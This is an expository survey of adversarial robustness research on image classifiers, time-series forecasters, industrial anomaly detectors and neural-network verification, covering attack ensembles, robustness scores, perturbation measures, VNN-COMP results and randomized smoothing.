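If no single attack is best on every image, a tester can run several and keep the smallest distance any of them finds. But giving each attack the same number of queries wastes some queries, because an attack may stop improving after 200. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) described a way to divide a fixed number of queries among minimum-norm attacks.

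They started with seven attacks, including a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, and added variants with random starts or particular target labels. At each step, their greedy method makes the addition that raises the average AOI most per extra query. If 200 more queries for one attack would raise the AOI by 0.4 points, and 1,000 for another would raise it by 1 point, the method chooses the first. It stops when it has used all the queries or when no addition raises the average AOI. It may miss the best combination, but trying every combination would take far too long.

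The researchers built attack ensembles for four norms, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The best division of queries among attacks varied by norm. Under ℓ0, σ-zero and its random restarts received 3,200 of the first 4,000 queries, while the ℓ2 ensemble spread its first 4,000 over three different attacks.

The study used 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 of the models and then tested them on the other 13. AutoAttack, the standard four-attack test, gives robust accuracy at a single budget, so they ran it at about ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. The table compares it with the 12,000-query ensembles on the 13 held-out models:

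| Norm | Ensemble's AOI equal or higher | Robust accuracy equal or lower at the standard budget | Average difference from AutoAttack at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The ℓ2 result is the most convincing, because the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on every model even at AutoAttack's standard budget. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, whose robust accuracy under ℓ2 was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with the ensemble. With only 4,000 queries, the ℓ2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,006.

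The comparison of whole curves is less certain. Where AutoAttack's real curve falls below the straight line between two tested budgets, using the line makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Under ℓ∞, the two methods' AOIs mostly differed by less than half a point, so this could affect some of the results. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version, but the ℓ0 ensemble came close to the full pool of attacks, with AOIs between 98.1% and 99.8%.

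The three query limits also allow a quick first test. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. This saves two thirds of the queries. However, the established model's curve is also only an upper estimate, so a stronger attack might lower it below the new model's curve.

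### Rank changes and the Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. Some of this movement reflects small differences in score. At the standard ℓ2 budget, the CIFAR-10 models in fifth to fourteenth place all scored between 62% and 71%, so a change of a few points could move a model several places. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of models changed order above the standard budget.

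The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) replaces these many rankings with one per norm. It compares each model with a hypothetical ideal model, whose distance for each image is the largest that any model in the pool achieved. A model's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve.

The larger of model A's and model B's distances on each of the four images is 5, 5, 9 and 9, which averages 7. Model A's average distance is 6, so its DOI is 6/7, or 86%. Model B's average is 5, so its DOI is 5/7, or 71%.

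The table shows how five of the CIFAR-10 models ranked out of 20:

| Trained against | ℓ0 rank | ℓ1 rank | ℓ2 rank | ℓ∞ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 attacks | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each of the four models trained against a single norm ranked first under that norm, but the model that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked in the bottom half under the other three. Even training against three norms at once did not give a high rank under all of them. A leaderboard that used only ℓ∞ would not show most of these differences, however many budgets it covered.

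The DOI changes the order of models more under some norms than others. Under ℓ∞, every CIFAR-10 model's DOI rank was within two places of its rank at the standard budget of 8/255. Under ℓ2, the model trained against ℓ1 attacks rose from 14th at the standard budget to third by DOI. It was average against small ℓ2 changes but held up unusually well against larger ones.

### Whether one area-based score is better

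An area score uses every budget, so a developer cannot improve it just by choosing a convenient budget. But it still depends on several other choices.

One is the range of budgets. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), for example, averages accuracy under attack over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35. The choice of range can decide which model wins:

| Average robust accuracy | Model A | Model B |
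|---|---|---|
| Budgets from 0 to 6/255 | 75% | 83% |
| Budgets from 0 to 9/255 | 67% | 56% |

The DOI avoids this choice by continuing until even the ideal model fails on every image. But this means a model can score higher by withstanding changes so large that a person might no longer recognize the picture. A few images can also dominate the average. A model with distances of 1, 1, 1 and 29 has an average of 8 and would score higher than both A and B, although a budget of 1/255 is enough to make it misclassify three quarters of its images. Risse and colleagues favour full curves, but accept that testers still need to judge which changes count as small, and that the answer depends on the data.

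The pool of models affects the size of the scores but not their order. Adding a very robust model raises the area for the ideal model, which lowers every other model's DOI by the same proportion. A DOI of 80% from one pool is therefore not comparable with 80% from another.

The choice of attacks can change how the models rank. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that a model with masked gradients could look more robust than it is. Its inflated distances would raise its own score and might also lower other models' scores by making the ideal model look stronger. AutoAttack has some protection against this because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The DOI rankings barely changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, but giving the same kinds of attack more queries would not reveal masked gradients.

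An engineer who already knows the relevant budget may need only one point on the curve. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 4/255, model B is the right choice, even though model A has the larger area and the higher DOI. For a single ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack is the better tool on the present evidence. It was stronger than the 12,000-query ensemble on eight of the 13 held-out models and used at most 6,691 queries on any of them. The full curve is more useful when the budget is uncertain or when researchers want to compare training methods for many possible uses.

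### Predicting failures under longer attacks

Even with the same limit on perturbation size, a ten-step attack may miss harmful changes that a 200-step attack would find. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tries to predict from a short attack which models a longer one would break. In the paper, "budget" mainly means the number of steps rather than the size of the change.

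Their method records four numbers for each image that the model classifies correctly:

- M, the margin, is the score of the true label minus the score of its closest competitor.
- L is the largest drop in the margin that the gradient at the clean image predicts within the perturbation budget.
- D₁ is the drop that a single attack step achieves.
- D₁₀ is the drop that ten steps of PGD achieve, or D₁ if that is larger.

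Dividing by L makes different models comparable and gives three "margin-drop coordinates":

- slack = M / L
- shortfall = (L − D₁) / L
- drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L

The image survives if slack + shortfall − 1 − drift is above zero, that is, if M is larger than D₁₀. If M is 6, L is 4, D₁ is 3 and D₁₀ is 5, the slack is 1.5, the shortfall 0.25 and the drift 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the image survives. But D₁₀ is well above D₁, which suggests that further steps might increase it more.

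Huang and colleagues tested this on 42 pretrained image networks, adding a simple classifier to each. Under an ℓ2 attack, the share of ViT-B/16's correctly classified images that survived fell from 60.1% after ten steps to 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2.0 points. Across all 42 networks, the rank correlation with this later loss was −0.006 for the survival rate after ten steps and 0.81 for the median drift. In a separate group of 11 networks, the correlation for drift was 0.88.

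This could save computation, because the 200-step attack took about 19 times as long. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points under the longer attack. If a tester could run it on only 11 networks, choosing those with the most drift would find 11 of the 17, while choosing those with the best ten-step survival rates would find five, about as many as choosing at random.

In a smaller check, the researchers tested whether drift also predicts failures at larger perturbation budgets. For 40 of the networks, they compared drift at one ℓ2 budget with the share of surviving images that failed at a larger one. The average rank correlation was 0.62 over ten pairs of budgets between 0.10 and 0.40. The prediction was weakest between 0.30 and 0.40, where most networks had already failed.

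Drift only ranks networks by risk, so it cannot replace a curve. The evidence also comes mostly from networks not trained to resist attacks. Four robust networks lost no accuracy when the attack increased from 10 to 200 steps at the main perturbation budget. It is still unclear whether drift would add useful information for models like those on RobustBench.

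## Adversarial attacks on time-series models

The algorithms that attack image classifiers also work on time series, because both kinds of input are lists of numbers. The definition of a small change is harder to carry over.

### Why image norms fit signals poorly

Suppose a sensor records a pulse as 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0. The table measures three altered versions in five ways.

| Altered recording | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Largest jump in δ | Change in mean | DTW |
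|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 (pulse comes one step late) | 5 | 7.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 5, 0, 2, 0 (small extra pulse) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 6, 1, 1, 1 (every reading rises by 1) | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The "largest jump" column gives the biggest difference between the changes made to two neighbouring readings. Dynamic time warping (DTW) matches the readings of two series in order, allowing one reading to match several, and adds up the differences between matched readings for the best match.

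The late pulse is the largest change under both norms, although a slight delay often doesn't change the correct label. The extra pulse is a much smaller change under both norms, although it could look like an additional beat on a heart recording.

When a recording has several channels, a single perturbation budget may apply to different units. A budget of 0.5 allows a change of half a degree in temperature and half a bar in pressure, and one of these may be trivial while the other is dangerous. Testers can standardize the channels or give each sensor its own budget.

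A limit on a perturbation's norm can allow changes that alter the correct label. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, examined a dataset of chlorine concentrations. Some recordings from different classes were at most 0.3 apart in ℓ2 norm, about the size of the changes that FGSM made with a budget of 0.3. An attack of that size could turn a recording into a genuine example of another class, and a classifier would then be right to change its answer.

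### Limits on smoothness and statistics

One alternative is to limit how abruptly the perturbation changes from one reading to the next. FGSM moves almost every reading up or down by the full budget, which can make a smooth curve visibly jagged. Pialla and Bergmeir (2023) investigated smooth perturbations in *Time series adversarial attacks*. A smoothness limit alone is not enough. It would allow the third change in the table at any size, because a constant shift has no jumps, and it would rank the late pulse as the most extreme of the three changes.

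Belkhouja and Doppa's method, TSA-STAT, limits changes to summary statistics. For each statistic S_i and each channel, the altered recording must satisfy

|S_i(x_adv) − S_i(x)| ≤ ε_i.

The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate). In practice, the attack adds differences in these statistics to its loss as a penalty instead of enforcing strict limits.

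TSA-STAT also replaces the usual added perturbation δ with a polynomial, such as x_adv = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with separate coefficients for each reading. This cannot allow more adversarial examples for a single recording, because any altered recording equals the original plus some δ, although Belkhouja and Doppa argue that the polynomial does allow more. The polynomial can help when an attacker wants one set of coefficients that works on many recordings, because the change then adapts to each recording.

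Belkhouja and Doppa also trained classifiers on the altered recordings. Training on TSA-STAT examples raised accuracy on unaltered data from 90% to 97% for one network on one dataset, and from 83% to 96% for another network on the chlorine data. Training on norm-bounded examples tended to lower accuracy, which they attribute to wrong labels. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, but adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy on images too, where the labels are not in doubt.

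The main weakness of these statistics is that they ignore order, so reversing a recording changes none of them. Autocorrelation, which compares a series with a delayed copy of itself, depends on order. Belkhouja and Doppa considered it but left it out of the final set.

### Distances that allow stretching in time

RO-TS is a training method built on a distance similar to DTW. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, adjust a network's weights to minimise the worst value, over all perturbations δ, of

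L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · D(x, x + δ).

The first term rewards the attacker for raising the loss, and the second charges for distance from the original. D is based on the global alignment kernel, which combines every possible way of matching the two series:

D(x, x′) = −ν · log Σ exp(−d_π / ν)

Here d_π is the total difference under one matching π, and the sum covers all matchings. As ν approaches zero, D approaches the DTW distance. Unlike DTW, D changes smoothly, so the training program can calculate its gradient. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the square of the series length, so RO-TS samples only a fraction of the matchings (15% in the experiments).

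Networks trained with RO-TS were more accurate on most datasets than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples. To isolate the effect of RO-TS's alignment distance, the researchers also ran the method with Euclidean distance. The alignment distance did much better on three of the datasets they discuss and about equally well on two others. But they tested all these networks with FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to stretching in time.

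Stretching a series in time can also change its meaning. The DTW distance between 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0, 5, 5, 0 is zero, although the second pulse lasts twice as long. On an ECG, the length of an interval can be the sign a doctor is looking for.

### The 2019 attacks on 85 datasets

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) was the first broad test of attacks on time-series classifiers. It used attacks developed for images against a ResNet on all 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, a standard collection that includes food spectra, engine noise and electricity use. With each reading changed by at most 0.1, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average. The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, reduced it by 56.89%.

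These percentages are most likely percentage points, though the paper does not define them. For a dataset of beef spectra with 30 test recordings, it gives reductions of 56.7% and 66.7%, which correspond to 17 and 20 recordings out of 30. A relative fall of 56.7% would be possible only if the network had originally classified all 30 correctly, in which case the relative fall and the fall in percentage points would be the same.

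On a dataset of ham spectra, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%. On coffee spectra, FGSM reduced it from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between the two kinds of bean.

Some datasets resisted:

- **DiatomSizeReduction** was the only one on which the attacks did not lower accuracy. It has 16 training examples, and the network was only 30% accurate before the attack, so this is not a sign of robustness.
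- **CBF, Two Patterns and Synthetic Control**, which contain simulated signals, were among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that their classes follow simple patterns that small changes don't disturb.
- **ItalyPowerDemand** was the second hardest. Each series has only 24 readings, which gives an attacker few values to change, and the attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3.

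The altered recordings also reduced accuracy by 38.2% and 42.8% on a second network that the attacks had not used. On engine noise, FGSM stopped working at larger perturbation budgets, where its single step can overshoot, while BIM brought accuracy close to zero.

### Scoring an attack on a forecast

An attacker tries to increase the size of a forecaster's error, because there is no class label to flip. The attacker usually doesn't know the future values, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, use the model's original forecast in their place. They search for a change to the history that moves the new forecast as far as possible from the original, and score the attack by the relative rise in error, much as CrowdCC does for corruptions.

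A score of 0 means that the attack did not change the size of the error, and a score of 1 means that the error doubled. Suppose the true value is 100 and the original forecast is 90. An attack that moves the forecast to 70 raises the error from 10 to 30 and scores 2. An attack that moves it to 110 shifts the forecast by the same amount but scores 0, because the error is still 10. An attack can also slightly improve a forecast by accident, which gives a negative score, and one of the published averages is negative.

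In a targeted attack, the attacker instead chooses a false forecast for the model to produce, such as the original forecast flipped upside down or with an added upward drift. The score is the fraction of the distance from the original forecast to this target that the attack closes.

### Attacks on time-series foundation models

Zhang and colleagues used these scores to test six foundation models, which are large forecasters pretrained on data from many fields and applied to new series without further training. Each model received 128 past readings. The attack budget limited the share of readings that the attacker could change and the size of each change. Each limit was set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, giving 16 combinations. The attacks changed the most recent readings because forecasts were most sensitive to those.

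The evaluation ran PGD for 300 steps on the four models with usable gradients. On all six models, it ran SimBA, a black-box attack that tries one change at a time and keeps those that help the attack. The table gives the average scores over eight datasets.

| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.05 | 2.24 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.35 |
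| Chronos | – | 0.43 |

TimesFM did by far the worst. On solar power data, PGD raised its error about 50-fold, from 36% of the average reading to roughly 18 times the average. The other models with PGD results had similar clean errors on that dataset, so measuring the increase relative to clean error does not explain the gap.

TimeMoE looks the most robust under PGD, but SimBA damaged it more than PGD did on all eight datasets, which suggests gradient masking. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its parts, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this switching disrupts the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS round their inputs to fixed levels, which blocks ordinary PGD. An adaptive attack could get around the rounding, so their scores may also overstate their robustness. UniTS has the best evidence of robustness because it did well under both attacks.

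Targeted PGD attacks on TimesFM closed 80% of the distance to a forecast with a steady drift and 58% of the distance to an upside-down one. Changing only part of the forecast was harder, and those attacks closed at most 47% of the distance.

Giving the models a longer history improved their forecasts on clean data but also gave the attacker more readings to change. When the attacker could alter half of the readings, extending the history from 128 to 512 raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold.

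Many of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues describe as minimal were not. On standardized data, the largest budget lets an attacker move every reading by a full standard deviation. The researchers also scale the budget by the variance of the history instead of its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10, the variance is 100, and a budget of 0.25 allows changes of 25, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the same budget allows changes of only 0.025 standard deviations. The limit is still the same for all models tested on the same series, but scores from different datasets are hard to compare unless the tester standardizes the data first.

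### Realistic attacks on industrial detectors

Industrial control systems use sensor readings to run equipment such as pumps and valves, and intrusion detectors check the readings for signs of tampering. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) reports that FGSM and PGD reduced the performance of leading anomaly detectors to as low as 0%. But these attacks need gradients, and an intruder at a water plant is unlikely to have a copy of the detector from which to compute them.

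*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, June 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who can alter sensor readings on their way to the controllers and see whether the detector raises an alarm. The attacker can't change the commands to pumps and valves and doesn't know how the detector prepares its data.

Many detectors first cut the data into overlapping windows, and an attacker can work out the window length by counting outputs. Without padding, N readings give (N − L)/S + 1 windows, where L is the window length and S is the step between windows. If 60 readings give 57 outputs and 61 give 58, the step must be 1 and the length 4. Each reading then appears in up to four windows. Altering the windows separately could give one reading four different values, but a sensor can send only one, so Ghosh and colleagues require the changes to agree across windows. They also keep readings within each sensor's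 valid range and limit sudden jumps.

CorrShift takes a batch of consecutive readings and shifts each sensor's readings by a constant 1% of that sensor's range in the batch. It shifts sensors that normally rise together in the same direction, and sensors that normally move oppositely in opposite directions. It tries each sensor as the starting point and keeps the version that causes the most mistakes.

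Ghosh and colleagues tested 14 detectors on data from two water systems, one real and one simulated. These are five of the ten they tested on the real one:

| Detector | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under CorrShift | Intrusions caught under CorrShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.4% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 96.0% | 12.1% | 100% |
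| Neural network with smoothing filter | 97.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% |

Ten of the 14 detectors missed almost every intrusion. An accuracy of 0% means that a detector missed every intrusion and also raised a false alarm on every normal reading. Hiding an intrusion and flooding operators with false alarms are different goals, so if the attacker wants to stay hidden, the share of intrusions caught is a better measure of the attack than accuracy.

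Intrusions make up about 12.1% of the data, so a detector that always raises the alarm would get exactly the same scores as the support vector machine. This suggests that the support vector machine kept no robustness, although Ghosh and colleagues say it kept some. The network with the smoothing filter did keep some robustness. A smoothing filter does not remove a constant shift, but this one averages over 101 readings and each batch contained only 60, so opposite shifts in different batches may have partly cancelled out.

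Some detectors were poor even before the attack. On the simulated system, about 90% of readings are normal, so always answering "normal" would be about 90% accurate. The four detectors tested there were between 67% and 78% accurate.

Attacks made for one detector often worked on another. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, CorrShift examples made for a deep network that reads windows caused the random forest to make mistakes on 90% of readings. Examples made for a decision tree that reads windows caused the convolutional network, which reads one moment at a time, to make mistakes on only 12.1%. They conclude that attacks transfer poorly between the two kinds of detector. But 12.1% is again the share of intrusions in the data, so the network may have labelled everything normal and missed every intrusion, which would be a complete success for an attacker trying to hide.

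CorrShift only approximates the physics of a plant. If the reported flow into a tank rises by a constant amount and the outflow does not, the water level should climb steadily. CorrShift would instead raise the reported level once and keep it there. A simple check that compares the flows with the change in level might catch an attack that these detectors miss.

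## Formal proofs and statistical guarantees

A certificate, unlike a failed attack, guarantees that no change in a stated set will alter the model's prediction, even a change that no current attack would find. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a valid certificate. A better attack can therefore lower a model's accuracy under attack, but not its certified accuracy.

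### Interval propagation

The simplest proofs calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. Suppose a neuron has inputs 1 and 0.5 and weights 1 and −2, and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The inputs then lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and between 0.4 and 0.6, so the limits of the sum z = x₁ − 2x₂ are:

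- lowest: 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.3
- highest: 1.1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3

After the ReLU, the output is between 0 and 0.3. A program repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for the true label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

### Why an approximate method can miss a robust model

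Suppose a second neuron has the same inputs but weights −1 and 2. Its output also lies between 0 and 0.3. If the network changes its answer when the two outputs add up to more than 0.5, interval propagation cannot certify it, because the two upper limits add up to 0.6. But the network is robust, because the neurons' weighted sums are always equal and opposite, so at most one neuron is active at a time and the total never exceeds 0.3. Interval propagation misses this because it treats the neurons as independent.

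Interval propagation is an approximate method, meaning it either proves robustness or gives no answer. Exact methods, given enough time, either prove robustness or find a harmful change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that exact methods had not yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs.

Better approximations keep track of how neurons depend on the same inputs. For example, when z is between −0.3 and 0.3, the ReLU's output is never above the straight line (z + 0.3)/2. The corresponding upper bound for the second neuron is (−z + 0.3)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels z and gives 0.3, which is enough for a proof. This approach is called linear bound propagation.

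### Branch-and-bound and mixed-integer encoding

Branch-and-bound divides a problem into cases until it can settle each one. In the example, if z is positive, the first neuron outputs at most 0.3 and the second outputs zero. If z is negative, the reverse is true. The total is below 0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof. Neurons whose sums are always positive or always negative need no split, but splitting on 30 others could produce over a billion cases. Verification tools therefore calculate bounds for each case and split only the cases those bounds don't settle.

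Another exact method turns the network into a set of equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver. Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, describe an encoding that gives each ReLU a switch θ, which must be 0 or 1. If h is the output and M is at least as large as any possible value of z or −z, the constraints are:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
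- h ≤ M·θ
- h ≤ z + M·(1 − θ)

With θ = 1, these constraints force h to equal z, and with θ = 0 they force h to be zero. In the example, M could be 0.3. The solver searches for inputs and switch settings that change the prediction. If none exist, the network is robust. This is a mixed-integer problem because the switches are whole numbers while the other values vary continuously. The tool MIPVerify uses bounds on each neuron to tighten the constraints.

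### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests such tools every year. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, and uses mixed-integer encoding for some smaller networks. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems. Its developers created it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

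| Task | Network parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Suitable advice over ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts (Collins RUL) | 60,000–262,000 | Stable and plausible estimates from sensor data | 62 of 62 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when each value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
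| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label under small changes | 160 of 200 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 138 million | Same label when between one pixel and all pixels change | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of the properties to be verified for it allow only one pixel to change. The transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and their benchmark excludes images that a simple method could certify or for which PGD, with 1,000 restarts, found a harmful change. For the 77 images that α,β-CROWN left undecided, it found neither a successful attack nor a proof.

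The aircraft-parts benchmark uses time series from several sensors. Some properties limit how much the estimated lifetime may change when 2 to 16 readings vary by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to change in the right direction when readings rise or fall, or to stay within an expected range. Seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17.

A simple tool that used PGD and linear bound propagation without branch-and-bound found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. On a malware classifier it proved 120 properties, one fewer than the winner. On CIFAR-100 it proved none and the winner proved 127, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the images that basic linear bounds could certify.

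Undecided images can make it impossible to say which of two models is more robust. One of the benchmarks used CIFAR-10 networks that their developers had trained to be easy to certify. With a budget of 2/255 and up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN gave these results:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

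The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network may be more robust. The standard network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

At a budget of 8/255, the best of these networks had a certified accuracy of 35.5%, with 1.3% of images undecided. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 36.8%, about half the 73.7% that the leading RobustBench model scores under AutoAttack. The undecided images account for at most 1.3 points of this gap, so most of it must come from the networks themselves. Training a network to be easy to certify can evidently greatly reduce its accuracy.

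Verification software can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or invalid counterexample. The winner had one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The organisers don't know the correct answer to most problems, so they discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 transformer images, far more than the winner. No other tool found a valid counterexample to these, but ACT had ten incorrect results elsewhere, and a benchmark without known counterexamples is a weak check. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can matter when two scores are almost equal. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

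### Networks built for certification

Developers can instead design a network so that its output cannot change quickly as its input changes. If an input change of ℓ2 size d can move the output by at most K·d, then K is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For a two-class network that classifies by the sign of its score, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by K. With a score of 0.6 and a K of 2, no input change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer.

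For an ordinary network, multiplying the bounds for each layer usually gives a K that is much too large. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if no input produces such growth. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using operations that never increase distances, so K is 1 for the whole network. Many of these operations preserve distances exactly, which keeps the bound tight. A proof then takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

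This allowed them to certify networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a network trained for a radius of 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Another, trained for a radius of 36/255, had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. Even a radius of 1 is small for a picture with 150,528 colour values, since changing every value by 1/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5.

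### Bounds from random sampling

If testers care about random corruption rather than attacks, they can bound the failure rate without analysing the network. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit is

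1 − α^(1/n),

where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and one in a million takes about three million. If the model fails three times in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

The bound holds only for the distribution of inputs and corruptions that the tester sampled. If the trials are spread evenly over five severity levels and all the failures occur at the highest, an overall failure rate of 1% means a rate of 5% at that level. The trials must also be independent, so 300 overlapping windows from one sensor recording do not count as 300 trials. Even if the failure rate is below 1%, an attacker might find a harmful change for every image.

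### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of sampling to prove robustness against the worst change within a radius. It does this by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs an ordinary network on each and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most likely label and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

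R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If p_A is at least 0.9, p_B is at most 0.1, and the formula simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst-case network that still gives the top label 90% of the time. Its boundary is flat and lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the input in the direction of the attack. Moving the input that far puts it on the boundary, where the top label's share falls to 50%. Any other network that starts at 90% keeps a share of at least 50% after a move of that size.

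The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the ordinary network inside it may still fail under a tiny perturbation. It also holds only at a chosen confidence level, because the tester has to estimate p_A from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per image. A test on 10,000 images could therefore produce up to about ten false certificates on average.

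Sampling also limits the radius that the method can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the maximum is about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, it is about 2.5σ.

On 500 ImageNet images, with the best noise level for each radius, Cohen and colleagues obtained:

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% |
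| 3 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 1, this 2019 result is well above LipNeXt's 22.4%, although smoothing gives a statistical guarantee and LipNeXt a mathematical proof. Smoothing also takes more computation. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. Making a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying images nearly ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network.

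More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognize. Choosing the best noise level for each image would help, but an attacker might then change the image enough to alter the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by using a second smoothed model to choose the noise level and certifying that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add up. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1, certified accuracy was 15.6% to 20.0% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. The method took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

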